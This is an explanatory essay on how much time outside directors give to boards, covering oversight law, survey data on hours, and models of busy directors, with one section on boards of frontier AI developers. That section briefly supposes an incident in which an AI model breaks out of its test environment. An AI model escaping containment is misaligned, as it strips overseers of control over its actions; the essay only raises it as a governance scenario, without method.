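# Directors' time budgets and busy boards, from ordinary companies to frontier AI developers

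## What outside directors do and why their time is scarce

A board of directors, usually around ten people at a large company, holds final authority over the company's affairs. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs most large American companies, the board either manages the business itself or directs the people who do. At any sizable company, the board directs others. It appoints a chief executive, who runs the company day to day with a team of managers, and the directors meet several times a year to settle the largest questions and check on the rest.

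Some directors are also executives who work full-time for the company. An outside director is a board member whom the company does not employ. The British term is non-executive director (NED), and *NEDs reimagined*, a January 2026 review of the role by the Institute of Directors (IoD), a British professional body, treats the two terms as nearly interchangeable. According to the review, outside directors fill almost every board seat at many large American and British companies. Most of the votes on those boards therefore belong to people who spend most of their working time elsewhere.

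### The board's tasks and its committees

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists nine functions of a board in its principles of corporate governance. Boards guide strategy, approve budgets and oversee big investments and acquisitions. They choose the chief executive, decide that person's pay, plan for a successor and, when necessary, make the change early. They are responsible for the integrity of the accounts, watch for conflicts of interest, oversee what the company discloses and run the nomination of new directors. They also decide how much risk, and what kinds, the company should accept in pursuit of its goals. All of this work has to fit into the same few meetings, so a difficult merger leaves less time for everything else that year.

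Much of the detailed work happens in committees of three or four directors. Delaware law lets a board give a committee most of its powers, but not, for instance, the power to change the company's bylaws. Nearly every listed company has an audit committee. The *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), published by the FRC, the British accounting and governance regulator, calls for at least three independent outside directors on this committee, or two at smaller companies. Listed companies must follow the code or explain why they haven't. The audit committee checks the financial statements, reviews the internal auditors' work and, unless another committee has the job, reviews the company's controls against risk in general.

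Where a separate risk committee exists, it takes over that last job. Many countries require one at banks and other financial companies. The OECD argues for separating it from the audit committee partly because this keeps the audit committee from being overloaded and leaves more time for risk. According to the FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance*, the British code does not require a risk committee, although other rules may.

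A safety committee has a narrower brief, the harm that a company's products or operations could do to people. Boeing's board set one up for aircraft after the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision Reaffirming That Caremark Liability Turns*, 2026), and OpenAI's board has one for AI models. Committees let some directors go deeper than the full board could, but the same handful of people staff them, usually on top of ordinary board meetings. Under the OECD's principles, the whole board remains responsible for what it decides on a committee's advice.

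Researchers usually sort this work into two tasks, monitoring and advising. Monitoring means checking managers and, if necessary, stopping or replacing them. An audit committee that refuses to accept an optimistic valuation is monitoring, and so is a board that dismisses its chief executive. Advising means helping managers decide, as when a director who once took another company into Japan tells the chief executive what went wrong there. Under the British code, outside directors should do both. The 2003 Higgs Review, the government-commissioned study that defined the role in Britain, divided it into strategy, performance, risk and people. Strategy is largely advising, and the other three are mostly monitoring.

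Advising and monitoring make different demands on a director's time. Directors can draw much of their advice from experience in other jobs, which may well make the advice better. Monitoring depends on facts about the particular company, which outside directors have to learn mostly from the managers they are supposed to check. The OECD acknowledges that outside directors do not typically have the same access to information as managers. It suggests direct contact with people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, plus independent advice at the company's expense. The British code has a similar provision, but the IoD's commission found that companies do not always offer such support.

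### Why the role is part-time

Companies rarely have a board of full-time overseers, largely because outside directors are meant to be independent. Under the British code, at least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent outside directors. A director's independence comes into doubt if they worked for the company in the past five years, had a significant business relationship with it in the past three, receive pay from it beyond a director's fee, or have sat on the board for more than nine years. A director who worked at the company four days a week, for a matching salary, would be hard to distinguish from an employee and would have a lot to lose by opposing the chief executive.

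Some people the IoD interviewed thought the emphasis on independence had gone too far, leading outside directors to equate good governance with distance from the business. The commission left the formal criteria unchanged but asked outside directors to be more present in the companies they oversee.

Outside directors' time is also scarce because companies appoint them for experience gained elsewhere, whether in running a large firm, auditing one or working in a technical field. Those who still do that work can only take a board seat that leaves most of the week free. Many also sit on other boards. In 2024, 62% of non-executive directors at Britain's 150 largest listed companies had at least one other listed-company board commitment, according to figures from the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart cited by the IoD. The share with any outside work is at least that high, because the figure doesn't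 count seats at private companies, charities and universities.

The British code ties an outside director's fee to the time commitment and responsibilities of the role, and rules out share options and performance-related pay. Such a fee pays for only part of a director's year. A director who needs a full income has to get the rest from another job, savings or further board seats. The IoD reports that many outside directors think fees are too low for what the role now demands, particularly outside the large listed companies.

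Higher fees might persuade directors to give more hours, but a director who lives on one company's fee has a stronger reason to keep that seat. There is therefore some tradeoff between time and independence, and the best balance isn't obvious. The IoD's commission wants outside directors to learn continually, visit the business, and master AI tools, though it warns that these tools could add to the workload and make the role less clearly part-time. It recommends that each director discuss expected time and other roles with the chair at least once a year, but none of its twelve recommendations is a cap on board seats.

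### The duty of oversight

Directors of a Delaware company must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for reporting the company's central risks to the board, and must then monitor it. Lawyers call a lawsuit over a failure to do so a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Delaware case. Such claims are hard to win because the shareholder has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system or by consciously ignoring the one they had.

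Chief Justice Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, let one of these rare claims go forward. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had ten positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, during 2014, and managers knew about them. According to the shareholder's complaint, which the court had to read in the shareholder's favour at that stage, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety and no rule that managers report on it. The 2014 minutes mention sanitation only once, to record that an outside audit had gone well. The board met again on 19 February 2015 and did not discuss listeria. The first recall in the outbreak, which killed three people, came four days later.

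Longer meetings would not have helped the Blue Bell directors much if nobody had put listeria on the agenda. Time is useful to a board only when directors also have the information they need, which is why the duty of oversight centres on a reporting system. *A Director’s Duty of Oversight after Marchand in “Caremark” Case* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) advises boards to design that system around the risks specific to their own company.

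The law gives little guidance on how much time a director should spend. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and from carefully chosen experts. The state's official guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains that directors need to review only information material to a decision, since they "cannot spend forever on each one". Judges may ask how long directors had to study the papers, but they intervene only when directors have departed drastically from what a careful person would do. In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors over the door plug that blew out of one of its aircraft in flight in January 2024. The CLS Blue Sky Blog summarises the test as good-faith effort, which does not require directors to be all-knowing or infallible. A board can meet that standard even if it gave a serious danger far less attention than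 it needed.

### Busy, overboarded and distracted directors

In most research, a busy director is an outside director who holds three or more board seats, and a busy board is one on which at least half of the outside directors are busy. Researchers use seat counts for convenience, because they can get them from public filings but can seldom observe how many hours directors work.

A director is overboarded if they hold more board seats than a given investor, law or proxy adviser allows. Proxy advisers, the two largest of which are ISS and Glass Lewis, are firms that recommend to institutional investors how to vote at shareholder meetings. Because the limits vary, one investor can consider a director overboarded when another does not. A director is distracted when an event elsewhere, such as a crisis at another company or a serious illness in the family, temporarily draws their attention away.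 This can happen to a director with any number of seats.

A woman who is the full-time chief executive of a large manufacturer and sits on one outside board is not a busy director by the usual definition. Nor is she overboarded under a limit that allows a serving chief executive one outside seat, an arrangement the British code accepts. Yet her main job may take sixty hours a week, leaving the outside company whatever time remains. If a rival then launches a hostile bid for the manufacturer, she also becomes a distracted director, possibly for months, though she holds the same number of seats. A retired executive with three seats and no other work would count as busy by the same definition, but might have far more time for each company than she has for hers.

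Oversight depends on a director's time budget, the hours they can give to one company in a year, including meetings, reading, calls and travel. The number of board seats a director holds is a rough proxy for this, because it leaves out full-time jobs and counts chairing a bank's audit committee the same as ordinary membership of a quiet company's board.

### The boards of frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its board has the ordinary tasks and must also oversee catastrophic AI risk, the risk that an AI system causes or enables harm on a very large scale, for example through weapons, cyberattack or loss of human control. Directors may have to decide whether the company should release a new model when specialists dispute the test results, or whether to pause a training run that shows worrying signs when a pause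 is expensive and competitors carry on. After an incident, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, they may have to judge within hours or days whether management's response is adequate, whatever else they have scheduled that week. It seems plausible that a judge would treat such risks as central to an AI developer's business, by analogy with food safety at Blue Bell, but Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) noted in May, in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, that no Delaware court had yet ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk.

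### Whether a few days a month is enough

Directors commonly report spending a few days a month on a company. Three days a month is 36 days a year, while a full-time executive works well over 200. In that time, directors have to cover the accounts, pay, succession and strategy, as well as any safety reports. Is that enough to oversee a large company, especially one whose products might cause a catastrophe?

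No single kind of evidence can settle this. Surveys record the hours that directors say they work, but self-reports can be inaccurate. Comparisons between companies with busy and less busy boards cover thousands of firms, but companies choose their directors, so differences in results may come from the kind of company that attracts busy people. Natural experiments partly avoid that problem by studying what happens when an event the company did not choose changes a director's workload. Limits on board seats reflect investors' and lawmakers' judgements about how many are too many. There are too few frontier AI developers for any statistical analysis, so the available evidence is the public record of their directors' other commitments and task-by-task estimates of the hours that overseeing catastrophic risk would take.

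## What surveys say about directors' hours

The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2024) asked 751 American directors how much time they spend on board work. Those at public companies reported an average of 242 hours a year, or about 20 hours a month, and those at private companies reported 148 hours a year. The 242 hours cover board and committee meetings, travel, preparation, and conversations with managers and other directors between meetings.

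Spencer Stuart doesn't say whether directors with several seats answered for one company or for all of them together. One company seems more likely, because the firm compares the result with its 2023 survey, which asked about each director's most complex board. If so, three average public company seats would take 726 hours, over a third of a 2,000-hour working year. A director with a full-time job would have to work evenings, weekends and holidays, or give each company less time than the average.

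### Estimates from other surveys

A survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, gives a higher figure. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports that independent directors in the survey spend more than 300 hours a year, or about three days a month, up from less than 250 hours a year a decade earlier.

British surveys measure directors' time in days. Deloitte's *Non-executive director fees* (2023) puts a typical seat at a listed company at 35 to 45 days a year, compared with 22 to 36 in 2013. According to Personnel Today's *Non-executive director pay rises slow down for third consecutive year*, the accounting firm PwC found an average of 15 days in 2003, 20 in 2007 and then 21. These surveys used different methods, so the exact size of the increase is unclear, but the work has very likely grown. Korn Ferry (2026), another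 recruitment firm, surveyed more than 200 outside directors in the UK and Ireland, and 80% said the time commitment had risen over the past five years.

Companies give much smaller numbers. Board Agenda's *UK non-executive directors' pay falls in real terms* (2025) cites research by the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal, which found that few British companies disclose how much time they expect from an outside director. The companies that disclose a figure expect between 14 and 30 days. A company recruiting a director has some reason to state a modest number, and it can't know in advance whether the year will include a takeover bid.

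The longest annual series comes from the Institute of Directors in New Zealand. Its *IoD Directors' Fees Report* (2026) gives a median of 175 hours for 2026. For earlier years, its *2025 Directors’ Fees Report* gives 147 hours for 2020, 132 for 2021, 111 for 2022, 132 for 2023, 178 for 2024 and 161 for 2025. Many of these directors serve charities and small private companies. In the institute's *2025 Directors’ Fees Survey*, the median was 210 hours at listed companies, 147 at unlisted companies and 138 at not-for-profit organisations.

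*Toward a value-creating board*, from the consulting firm McKinsey, is older and dates from the mid-2010s, judging by its comparisons with surveys from 2011 and 2013. Directors reported spending an average of 33 days a year and said that 38 would be ideal. In 2011, they also wanted 38 days but were spending 28. *Time Commitment*, from Egon Zehnder, another recruitment firm, gives 20 to 40 days for an ordinary director, plus or minus 20 days, which taken literally is a range of 0 to 60 days.

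| Survey | Year | Who answered | Time per year | What counts as board work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer Stuart | 2024 | 751 US directors, 61% on public company boards | Mean: 242 hours public, 148 private, 200 overall | Meetings, travel, preparation, contact between meetings |
| Spencer Stuart | 2023 | 95 directors, for their most complex board | Mean: 321 hours public, 150 private, 278 overall | Meetings, travel, preparation |
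| NACD, reported by Sikora | 2025 | US independent directors, number not stated | Over 300 hours | Not stated |
| Deloitte | 2023 | British webinar audiences | Commonest answer: 35–45 days | Work for one listed company |
| Alvarez & Marsal, reported by Board Agenda | 2025 | British companies that disclose a figure | 14–30 days expected | Set by each company |
| Institute of Directors in New Zealand | 2026 | Survey covering 4,174 directorships | Median: 175 hours | Meetings, preparation, other duties such as site visits and training |
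| McKinsey | Mid-2010s | Directors in a global survey | Mean: 33 days, 38 wanted | Seven areas of board work |
| Egon Zehnder | Undated | Not stated | Most answers: 20–40 days, 40–60 for chairs | Meetings, preparation, informal conversations and more |

If a day is eight hours, directors of sizable listed companies estimate that they spend roughly 25 to 45 days a year on a board seat. European bank directors declare an average of 28 days to their supervisor, the ECB, which is within that range. The conversion from hours to days is loose because a director who reads papers for three hours on a Sunday might count that as a day's work, half a day or nothing.

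### Meetings, reading and travel

Spencer Stuart's 242 hours is a total, but other sources suggest how it breaks down. One is *The state of board effectiveness in 2025*, an article by Pantelides for Board Intelligence, which sells software for preparing board papers and so gains when directors conclude that their papers are too long. In the company's data, an average board meets eight times a year and each committee five times. At companies with a turnover above $100 million, a board meeting lasts 3 hours 48 minutes and covers 11 items, or about 21 minutes for each. Eight such meetings take about 30 hours a year, an eighth of the American average of 242.

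Small organisations show a similar pattern. The Institute of Directors in New Zealand found that directors in two not-for-profit roles worked medians of 126 and 146 hours a year, of which 35 and 36 hours were spent in meetings. Roughly three quarters of the work happened outside meetings.

Much of that work is reading. Board Intelligence found that the average set of board papers at companies with more than $600 million in revenue ran to 294 pages, up from 267 in 2023. With committee papers, the total approaches 600 pages a month. Pantelides says a director can read at most 30 pages an hour, so 600 pages would take at least 20 hours. That would use up the monthly hours of Spencer Stuart's average public company director, leaving none for meetings or travel. A board that meets eight times a year won't send out a full set of papers every month, but reading eight sets of 600 pages would still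 take 160 hours, or two thirds of the director's annual total.

In practice directors read much less. Board Intelligence says, based on its advisory work, that they spend three to four hours on each set of board papers. At 30 pages an hour they would read 90 to 120 pages, less than half of a 294-page set. Skipping pages is often sensible, because a good summary can make an appendix unnecessary. But managers write the summary, so it is a weak basis for monitoring them. Late papers also limit how much directors can read. In Board Intelligence's research, 55% of directors said they receive papers less than five working days before the meeting.

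The page counts are probably the most reliable of these figures, because anyone with the documents can check them. The reading speed of thirty pages an hour is more doubtful. It works out to two minutes a page, which is slow for a slide with one chart and fast for a dense note on legal provisions.

Committees may take more time than the full board. In its 2023 survey, Spencer Stuart asked directors how many hours a month they spent on each committee of their most demanding board, including preparation. Among public company directors, 43% spent six hours or more a month on the audit committee, compared with 27% on the compensation committee, which sets executives' pay, and 15% on the nominating and governance committee. Using the midpoint of each answer range, the average is about six hours a month for audit and a little under four for nominating and governance, or roughly 70 and 45 hours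 a year.

These figures give a rough breakdown of the 242 hours an American director spends on a board in a year. Board meetings take 30 hours, reading for them another 24 to 32, the audit committee 70 and the nominating committee 45. That leaves about 70 hours for travel, calls, site visits and anything unexpected. The breakdown combines several samples, and the committee figures are probably too high because they describe each person's most demanding board. It still suggests that an extra committee would add a lot to a director's workload. Fitting it into the remaining 70 hours would use up most of the time available for emergencies.

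Travel is the least useful part of the total for oversight, though some directors read on planes. A director who flies to eight meetings, at six hours per round trip, spends 48 hours in transit, a fifth of the American average of 242. A colleague who lives near head office could report the same total and spend those 48 hours on the company's work. One respondent to Spencer Stuart complained that flight schedules cut into executive sessions, which directors hold without managers and where difficult questions often come up. Over 90% of the directors in Korn Ferry's survey get no extra fee for travelling.

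Chairs spend more time on board work than other directors. Deloitte estimates 45 to 50 days a year for an outside director who chairs a committee, against 35 to 40 for one who doesn't. When it asked its webinar audiences where the time commitment had grown most, the most common answer was chairing a committee (33%). Egon Zehnder's respondents estimated 40 to 60 days for the chair of the whole board. New directors also need more time than average. In *Navigating the First Year*, its handbook for new directors, NACD tells them to expect orientation programmes and substantial study of the company on top of the usual meetings.

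### How far to trust the hours

All the directors' figures are self-reported. Few outside directors are likely to keep timesheets, so most are probably estimating from memory, and they have reasons to round up. A high number makes a director look diligent and helps the case for a higher fee. Some of the organisations that publish the figures also have a stake in them. Deloitte set out its estimate in a paper arguing that many British companies should review their fees, and Alvarez & Marsal has called for higher pay. This doesn't prove that the figures are inflated, and directors could also forget short calls and emails, which would lower their estimates.

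The samples are self-selected. Deloitte polled people who chose to attend its webinars. The Institute of Directors in New Zealand's *IoD Directors' Fees Survey* (2026) is open to anyone eligible, whether or not they are members. Conscientious directors may be more likely to respond, which would raise the average. The most overstretched directors may not get round to responding. Their absence could lower the average if they work long hours for one board, or raise it if they neglect several. Samples can also be small. NACD's latest survey of public company boards (2026) had 192 respondents, while the United States has thousands of public companies.

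A few directors who work unusually long hours can raise the mean above the median. Suppose nine directors each work 150 hours and a tenth, who is handling a crisis, works 600. The mean is 195 hours, but the median is 150. Real answers vary widely enough for this to matter. In Deloitte's poll, 8% of respondents said a typical seat takes 24 days or less, and 10% said it takes 60 days or more. Spencer Stuart and McKinsey report means while New Zealand's institute reports medians, so part of the difference between their figures may come from the choice of statistic.

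The large swings from year to year are the clearest reason to treat the results with caution. Spencer Stuart's overall average dropped from 278 hours in 2023 to 200 in 2024, which is hard to believe when 70% of directors in the 2024 survey said their hours had gone up. Spencer Stuart cautions against comparing the two averages, because the first came from a follow-up survey of only 95 people. The mix of respondents also changed. The 2023 averages were 321 hours at public companies and 150 at private ones, so an overall average of 278 means about three quarters of the 95 served public companies, compared with 61% a year later. That explains some of the drop, but not the fall from 321 to 242 hours among public company directors. The 2023 question was about the most complex board, which may explain part of the rest.

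New Zealand's survey is much larger, but its median still varies widely from year to year. It rose from 132 hours in 2023 to 178 in 2024, which the Institute of Directors in New Zealand attributed to fast-moving economic pressures in *Longer hours, fees flat as pressure on directors continues to increase* (2024). More people in low-paid or unpaid roles answered that year, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Directors working more hours for less, report finds*. That doesn't explain the rise, because not-for-profit directors report fewer hours than others and should have pulled the median down. Michael Fraser, a manager at the institute, compared the rise with the increase in hours during Covid-19, but the institute's medians fell from 147 hours in 2020 to 111 in 2022.

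Directors' hours fell to 161 in 2025 because directors spent less time on duties outside meetings and preparation, such as coaching the chief executive, making safety visits to sites, training and attending conferences, according to *Governance insights from the Directors’ Fees Report 2025-26* (Edgar, 2025). A survey that counted only meetings and reading would have shown little or no decline. So a difference of 20 or 30 hours between two surveys may come only from their different definitions.

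The surveys indicate that a typical board seat at a large company takes a few weeks of work a year, probably more than it did in the early 2000s. Seats at private companies and charities usually take less time. The surveys can't support more precise claims, such as that American directors work harder than New Zealanders or that hours rose by a given percentage last year.

### Whether effective boards work longer

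Advocates of longer hours would most like to use a comparison from McKinsey's survey. The survey sorted the boards of larger companies into three groups by directors' ratings of their board's overall impact, its effectiveness at 37 tasks and how its members worked together. Directors of "striving" boards, the group that rated itself effective at the most tasks, reported 41 days of board work a year. Directors of "complacent" boards, who thought highly of their overall contribution but poorly of their performance on most tasks, reported 28.

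The 13-day gap does not show that longer hours make a board more effective, partly because the same directors reported both their hours and their board's results. A director who likes to think of the board as hard-working may overstate both. Such ratings can be unreliable. In McKinsey's data, 44% of directors on complacent boards rated their overall impact as very high, compared with 26% of directors on striving boards.

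Effective boards could also lead directors to work longer hours, since people probably give more time to a board if its discussions are worthwhile and its chair listens to them. Or something else could produce both the effectiveness and the longer hours. A good chair might run better meetings and also recruit directors with more free time, and a large, closely regulated company might need longer hours and attract stronger candidates. Striving boards also differed from complacent ones in many respects besides hours. Their directors were more than twice as likely to report regular evaluations, and the survey cannot separate the effect of those evaluations from that of the extra days.

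Directors on the least effective boards reported 32 days, four more than those on complacent boards, so time doesn't rise steadily with effectiveness. A badly run company may keep its board busy. Events such as the pandemic can also clearly increase directors' hours. According to NACD, directors who considered their boards very effective in dealing with the pandemic reported 40 days of work in 2021, up from under 30 in 2019. Directors' own ratings are again the only measure of that effectiveness.

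It is still plausible that a board needs a minimum amount of time to do its job, and that 28 days is too few for some companies. Testing this would require an outside measure of performance and a change in hours that the board did not choose.

### Whether directors think they have enough time

In Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey, 74% of directors said their meetings had enough time to cover the relevant topics. Yet 70% wanted more discussion of strategy and performance, 44% wanted more on chief executive succession, and 41% wanted more on AI, which was a new option that year. A director could hold both views if other topics took up too much time, and 37% wanted less discussion of environmental and social matters. But 27% said no topic needed less discussion, so any of them who wanted more on AI were in effect asking for longer meetings.

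The 74% figure is also weak evidence about whether oversight is adequate. Directors can only judge whether they had time for what was on the agenda, and at Blue Bell the agenda did not include listeria. A board that spends twenty minutes on AI after a reassuring presentation may feel it had enough time. Wanting more discussion may be a better sign, because it means a director has at least noticed a gap.

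Directors' decisions about new seats are slightly better evidence than their opinions, because turning down a seat means giving something up. In New Zealand's 2025 survey, 32.8% of respondents had declined a board appointment, and 73% of those gave time as a reason. They already held a median of five roles, compared with three among all respondents. Edgar finds it reassuring that the people most at risk of overcommitment are limiting themselves. That may be right, but five roles at the 2025 median of 161 hours come to about 800 hours a year, and the survey can't show whether these directors stopped adding roles before or after their existing boards began to suffer.

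In Spencer Stuart's *Nominating/Governance Chair Survey 2025* (2025), 29% of nominating committee chairs said their board had at least one director who should be replaced. Of those, 22% gave being too busy elsewhere as a reason, while 57% mentioned overlong tenure. About 6% of all the chairs therefore wanted to replace someone at least partly for being too busy. Boards with an overstretched director are probably more common than that, because someone who has only skimmed the papers can still sound well prepared for 21 minutes, and a chair may tolerate an overstretched director who is otherwise valuable.

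## Theory: reputation, divided attention and the cost of learning a company

Economists interpret a director's multiple board seats in two ways. Under the reputation hypothesis, companies offer seats to people who have monitored managers well elsewhere, so holding many seats is a sign of ability. The busyness hypothesis is that each seat takes hours from the others, so holding many suggests that the director is overstretched.

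### Reputation as a reason to monitor

A shareholder with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to watch any one of them closely. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that top managers partly keep one another in check, because they compete for the top job and know the business well. But managers who control the board might agree to enrich themselves instead of competing. Fama thought outside directors could make this less likely by acting as "professional referees". They would have reason to do this well because companies looking for directors would judge them by their record. He expected this to work once the market for directors was highly developed.

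*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) described the incentive in more detail. Managers propose and carry out decisions, while the board approves the important ones and checks the results. Most outside directors were senior people at other large organisations, and their careers depended mainly on how they performed there. A board seat let them show that they were also good at controlling other people's decisions. Fama and Jensen thought this signal was credible when directors' fees were small and their standing would be badly damaged if failed oversight ended in a takeover.

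If companies reward good monitors with more seats, the number of seats is a rough measure of past performance. A director with four seats also has more to lose than a director with one, since they could lose the other three after a scandal at one company.

### Whether good monitors get more seats

Good monitoring may not lead to more board seats, because that depends on who does the hiring. Fama and Jensen thought it natural for managers to nominate outside directors when a company's internal controls work well, since managers know what expertise the board lacks. But a chief executive with a say in the choice may well avoid a director who helped dismiss a chief executive elsewhere. Masulis and Mobbs (2013), in *Independent director incentives*, contrast Fama and Jensen's view with that of Mace, who argued in 1971 that directors mainly want pay, prestige and experience. Such directors would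 concentrate on keeping their seats, which would give them a reason not to challenge management.

Levit and Malenko (2014), in *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance*, built a model in which a reputation for siding with either shareholders or managers can help a director win another board seat. The model has two identical companies with separate boards. Directors vote on whether to shift control from managers to shareholders, for example by separating the roles of chief executive and chair. Each director privately leans towards one side, and outsiders see only whether the measure passed. A seat may then open at either company, and whoever controls that company fills it. Shareholders recruit from a board that passed the measure, while managers recruit from one that blocked it.

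A director who wants another seat therefore has to guess who will control the other company. If directors expect shareholders to be in control, being tough on managers improves their chances, and their toughness helps make the expectation come true. If they expect managers to be in control, being docile improves their chances, and that expectation is self-fulfilling too. When directors care enough about further seats, both outcomes are stable. Two countries with similar companies could thus end up with very different boards, and holding many seats could indicate vigilance in one country and obedience in the other.

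This also complicates the case for seat limits. Letting directors hold more seats makes reputation matter more, which in the model strengthens good governance systems and weakens bad ones. Levit and Malenko conclude that limits are more likely to help where governance is weak, but they deliberately leave out the effect of extra seats on directors' time.

The evidence Levit and Malenko review is mixed on whether a shareholder-friendly reputation helps directors win seats. Coles and Hoi found that directors who rejected a set of anti-takeover protections in Pennsylvania were three times as likely to gain further seats as those who kept them. But Helland found that directors of companies charged with fraud went on to hold more outside seats, and Marshall found that directors who resigned over a disagreement lost seats in the next five years. A cross-country study with the same main title as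 Levit and Malenko's paper, *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance* (2015), may explain some of the conflict. It found that a shareholder-friendly reputation helped directors win seats in countries with strong investor protection and lost them seats where protection was weak. Levit and Malenko's model predicts this pattern, though the two groups of countries also differ in many other ways.

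Shareholders with the power to reward good directors may still fail to do so if they are distracted. Liu, Low and colleagues (2019) found in *Monitoring the Monitor* that distracted institutional investors are less likely to discipline ineffective directors, and that companies then appoint such directors more often. The number of board seats a director holds is therefore a noisy measure of how well they monitor managers. It may be a better measure of how well they advise, since managers and shareholders both want good advice.

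### How a director divides limited hours

The busyness hypothesis starts from directors' limited hours. Suppose a director has H hours a year to divide among n boards. Each board has a private weight, w, for the prestige, pay or interest the director gets from working on it. The director's benefit from spending h hours on a board is w × log(k + h). The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so the tenth hour of reading is worth less than the first. The positive constant k keeps the value of the first hour finite.

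One more hour on a board adds w/(k + h) to the director's benefit. At the best division this amount is the same on every board that gets any time, since otherwise the director would gain by moving an hour from one board to another. Writing W for the sum of the weights, and using the fact that the hours must add up to H, each board gets

h = (w/W) × (H + nk) − k.

If this comes out negative for some board, the director gives it no time and divides the hours among the rest.

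In an example with invented numbers, a director has 600 hours and three boards with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and k is 100.

| Situation | Board A (weight 3) | Board B (weight 2) | Board C (weight 1) | New board D (weight 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three seats | 350 hours | 200 hours | 50 hours | None |
| A fourth seat | 275 hours | 150 hours | 25 hours | 150 hours |
| Three seats, with a crisis that doubles A's weight | 500 hours | 100 hours | 0 hours | None |

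The table illustrates three predictions. Adding a seat reduces the attention every existing board gets, because the director takes some of the new board's 150 hours from each of the other three. A crisis at one company reduces the time left for the others. When Board A runs into trouble, the director halves the time for Board B and stops working on Board C, although nothing has changed at either company. A crisis in the director's main job would have a similar effect by reducing H.

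The least prestigious board also loses the largest share of its hours. When the director takes the fourth seat, Board A loses 21% of its hours, Board B 25% and Board C 50%. Board A still loses more hours than Board C, 75 against 25. The prediction about proportional losses is less secure than the other two because it depends on k. If k were zero, the first minutes on any board would be enormously valuable to the director, and all three boards would lose 25%. A positive k seems more realistic for a director who can neglect a small company for a while and keep the seat.

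Masulis and Mobbs argue along these lines, using a company's stock-market value as a measure of prestige. Among independent directors with several seats in their sample of large American companies from 1997 to 2006, the median director's largest company was worth 269% more than the smallest. One of these directors, Vernon Loucks, attended at least 75% of board meetings at the brewer Anheuser-Busch every year, but missed more than a quarter of meetings in each of two years at Affymetrix, a smaller company. Masulis and Mobbs found the same tendency across the sample.

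The weights reflect what the director gains, which can be very different from what the company needs. A small dairy with listeria in its plant needs a director's time far more than a large brewer does in a quiet year, but the director in this model may still spend more time on the brewer.

The model's biggest simplification is that H is fixed. A director who retires from a full-time job can add a seat without taking time from existing seats. Work for one board can also reduce the work for another, since an hour spent studying a new accounting rule for one audit committee may save an hour on the next.

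### The cost of learning a company

Directors have to understand a business before their hours on the board count towards oversight, which the discussion so far has ignored. Fama and Jensen call detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another "specific information". They expect a company's own managers to be the most influential board members because managers have this knowledge. Outside directors have to spend time acquiring it before they can tell whether a manager's account is plausible.

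A simple model of this defines useful oversight as hours worked minus a fixed number of hours spent learning, or zero if learning takes up all the hours. A director who works 240 hours, close to the American average of 242, has 90 useful hours if learning takes 150, but only 10 if it takes 230. Learning time is about 50% higher in the second case, and useful oversight is almost 90% lower. These figures are again illustrative, and how much technical complexity adds to directors' work is a separate empirical question.

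Each extra seat also reduces the time left for oversight, because the director has to learn another company. Suppose a director has 480 hours and each company takes 150 to learn. With two boards, each gets 240 hours, which leaves 90 for oversight. With three, each gets 160 hours, which leaves 10. The third seat cuts the hours per board by a third, but it cuts total oversight from 180 hours to 30.

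The formula probably overstates the problem, since it leaves out prior expertise, knowledge that stays useful for years and colleagues who share the work. Someone who has run a similar company may need 40 hours to learn what takes a newcomer 230. A board can also let one member master a technical subject and explain it to the others, although they then have to trust that person's judgement. Learning and oversight often overlap too, because a newcomer's basic question can expose a weak answer.

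How long the learning lasts matters most of the three. Suppose a director has 240 hours a year for a company that takes 230 hours to learn in the first year and 40 hours a year to keep up with afterwards. Over five years, the director has 810 hours left for useful work. If the business changes so fast that the director has to spend 230 hours on learning every year, only 50 hours are left. Long tenure is therefore a good remedy for a long learning period at a stable company, but a poor one where last year's knowledge is soon out of date.

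### Free-riding among directors

Directors share responsibility for a company, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others, which economists call free-riding. A director who spends a weekend on the accounts gives up the whole weekend, but shares the credit with the rest of the board if the work prevents a disaster.

If each of a board's ten directors reads the papers carefully and has an independent 20% chance of spotting a hidden problem, the board has an 89% chance of spotting it. If one director stops reading, the board's chance falls only to 87%, so that director can reasonably feel the effort isn't worth it. But if all ten reason this way and skim, leaving each with a 5% chance, the board's chance falls to 40%. Even the 89% is too high, because directors who read the same papers from the same managers will tend to miss the same things.

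Free-riding weakens the reputation hypothesis too. Outsiders can usually see how a company fared, but not which directors read the papers, so a diligent director and a lazy colleague may end up with much the same reputation. Levit and Malenko leave out any personal burden of voting against managers, but note that it would weaken directors' incentives, especially because of free-riding. In an extension of their model, making individual votes public ties each director's reputation more closely to their own conduct. This again favours whichever side chooses the directors, so where managers choose them, it could make directors more reluctant to oppose managers.

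Committees are a partial remedy. On a committee of four with the same 20% chances, one member's careful reading adds about 10 percentage points, compared with less than 3 on the board of ten. The temptation to skim is probably strongest for busy directors, who have other uses for each hour. One or two busy directors may do little harm if their colleagues have time, but when half the board is busy, they have fewer colleagues to rely on. This is a reason to study busy boards as well as busy directors.

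### How both hypotheses can hold at once

The reputation hypothesis is mainly about who gets many board seats, and the busyness hypothesis is about how those seats affect that person's work. Both can be true of the same director. Suppose an able director achieves as much in one hour as an ordinary director does in an hour and a half. With 600 hours and four boards, the able director gives each company 150 hours, worth 225 of the ordinary director's. An ordinary director with one board and 200 hours gives that company less. Comparing the two would suggest that busy directors are better, but the able director would give each company twice as much with only two boards.

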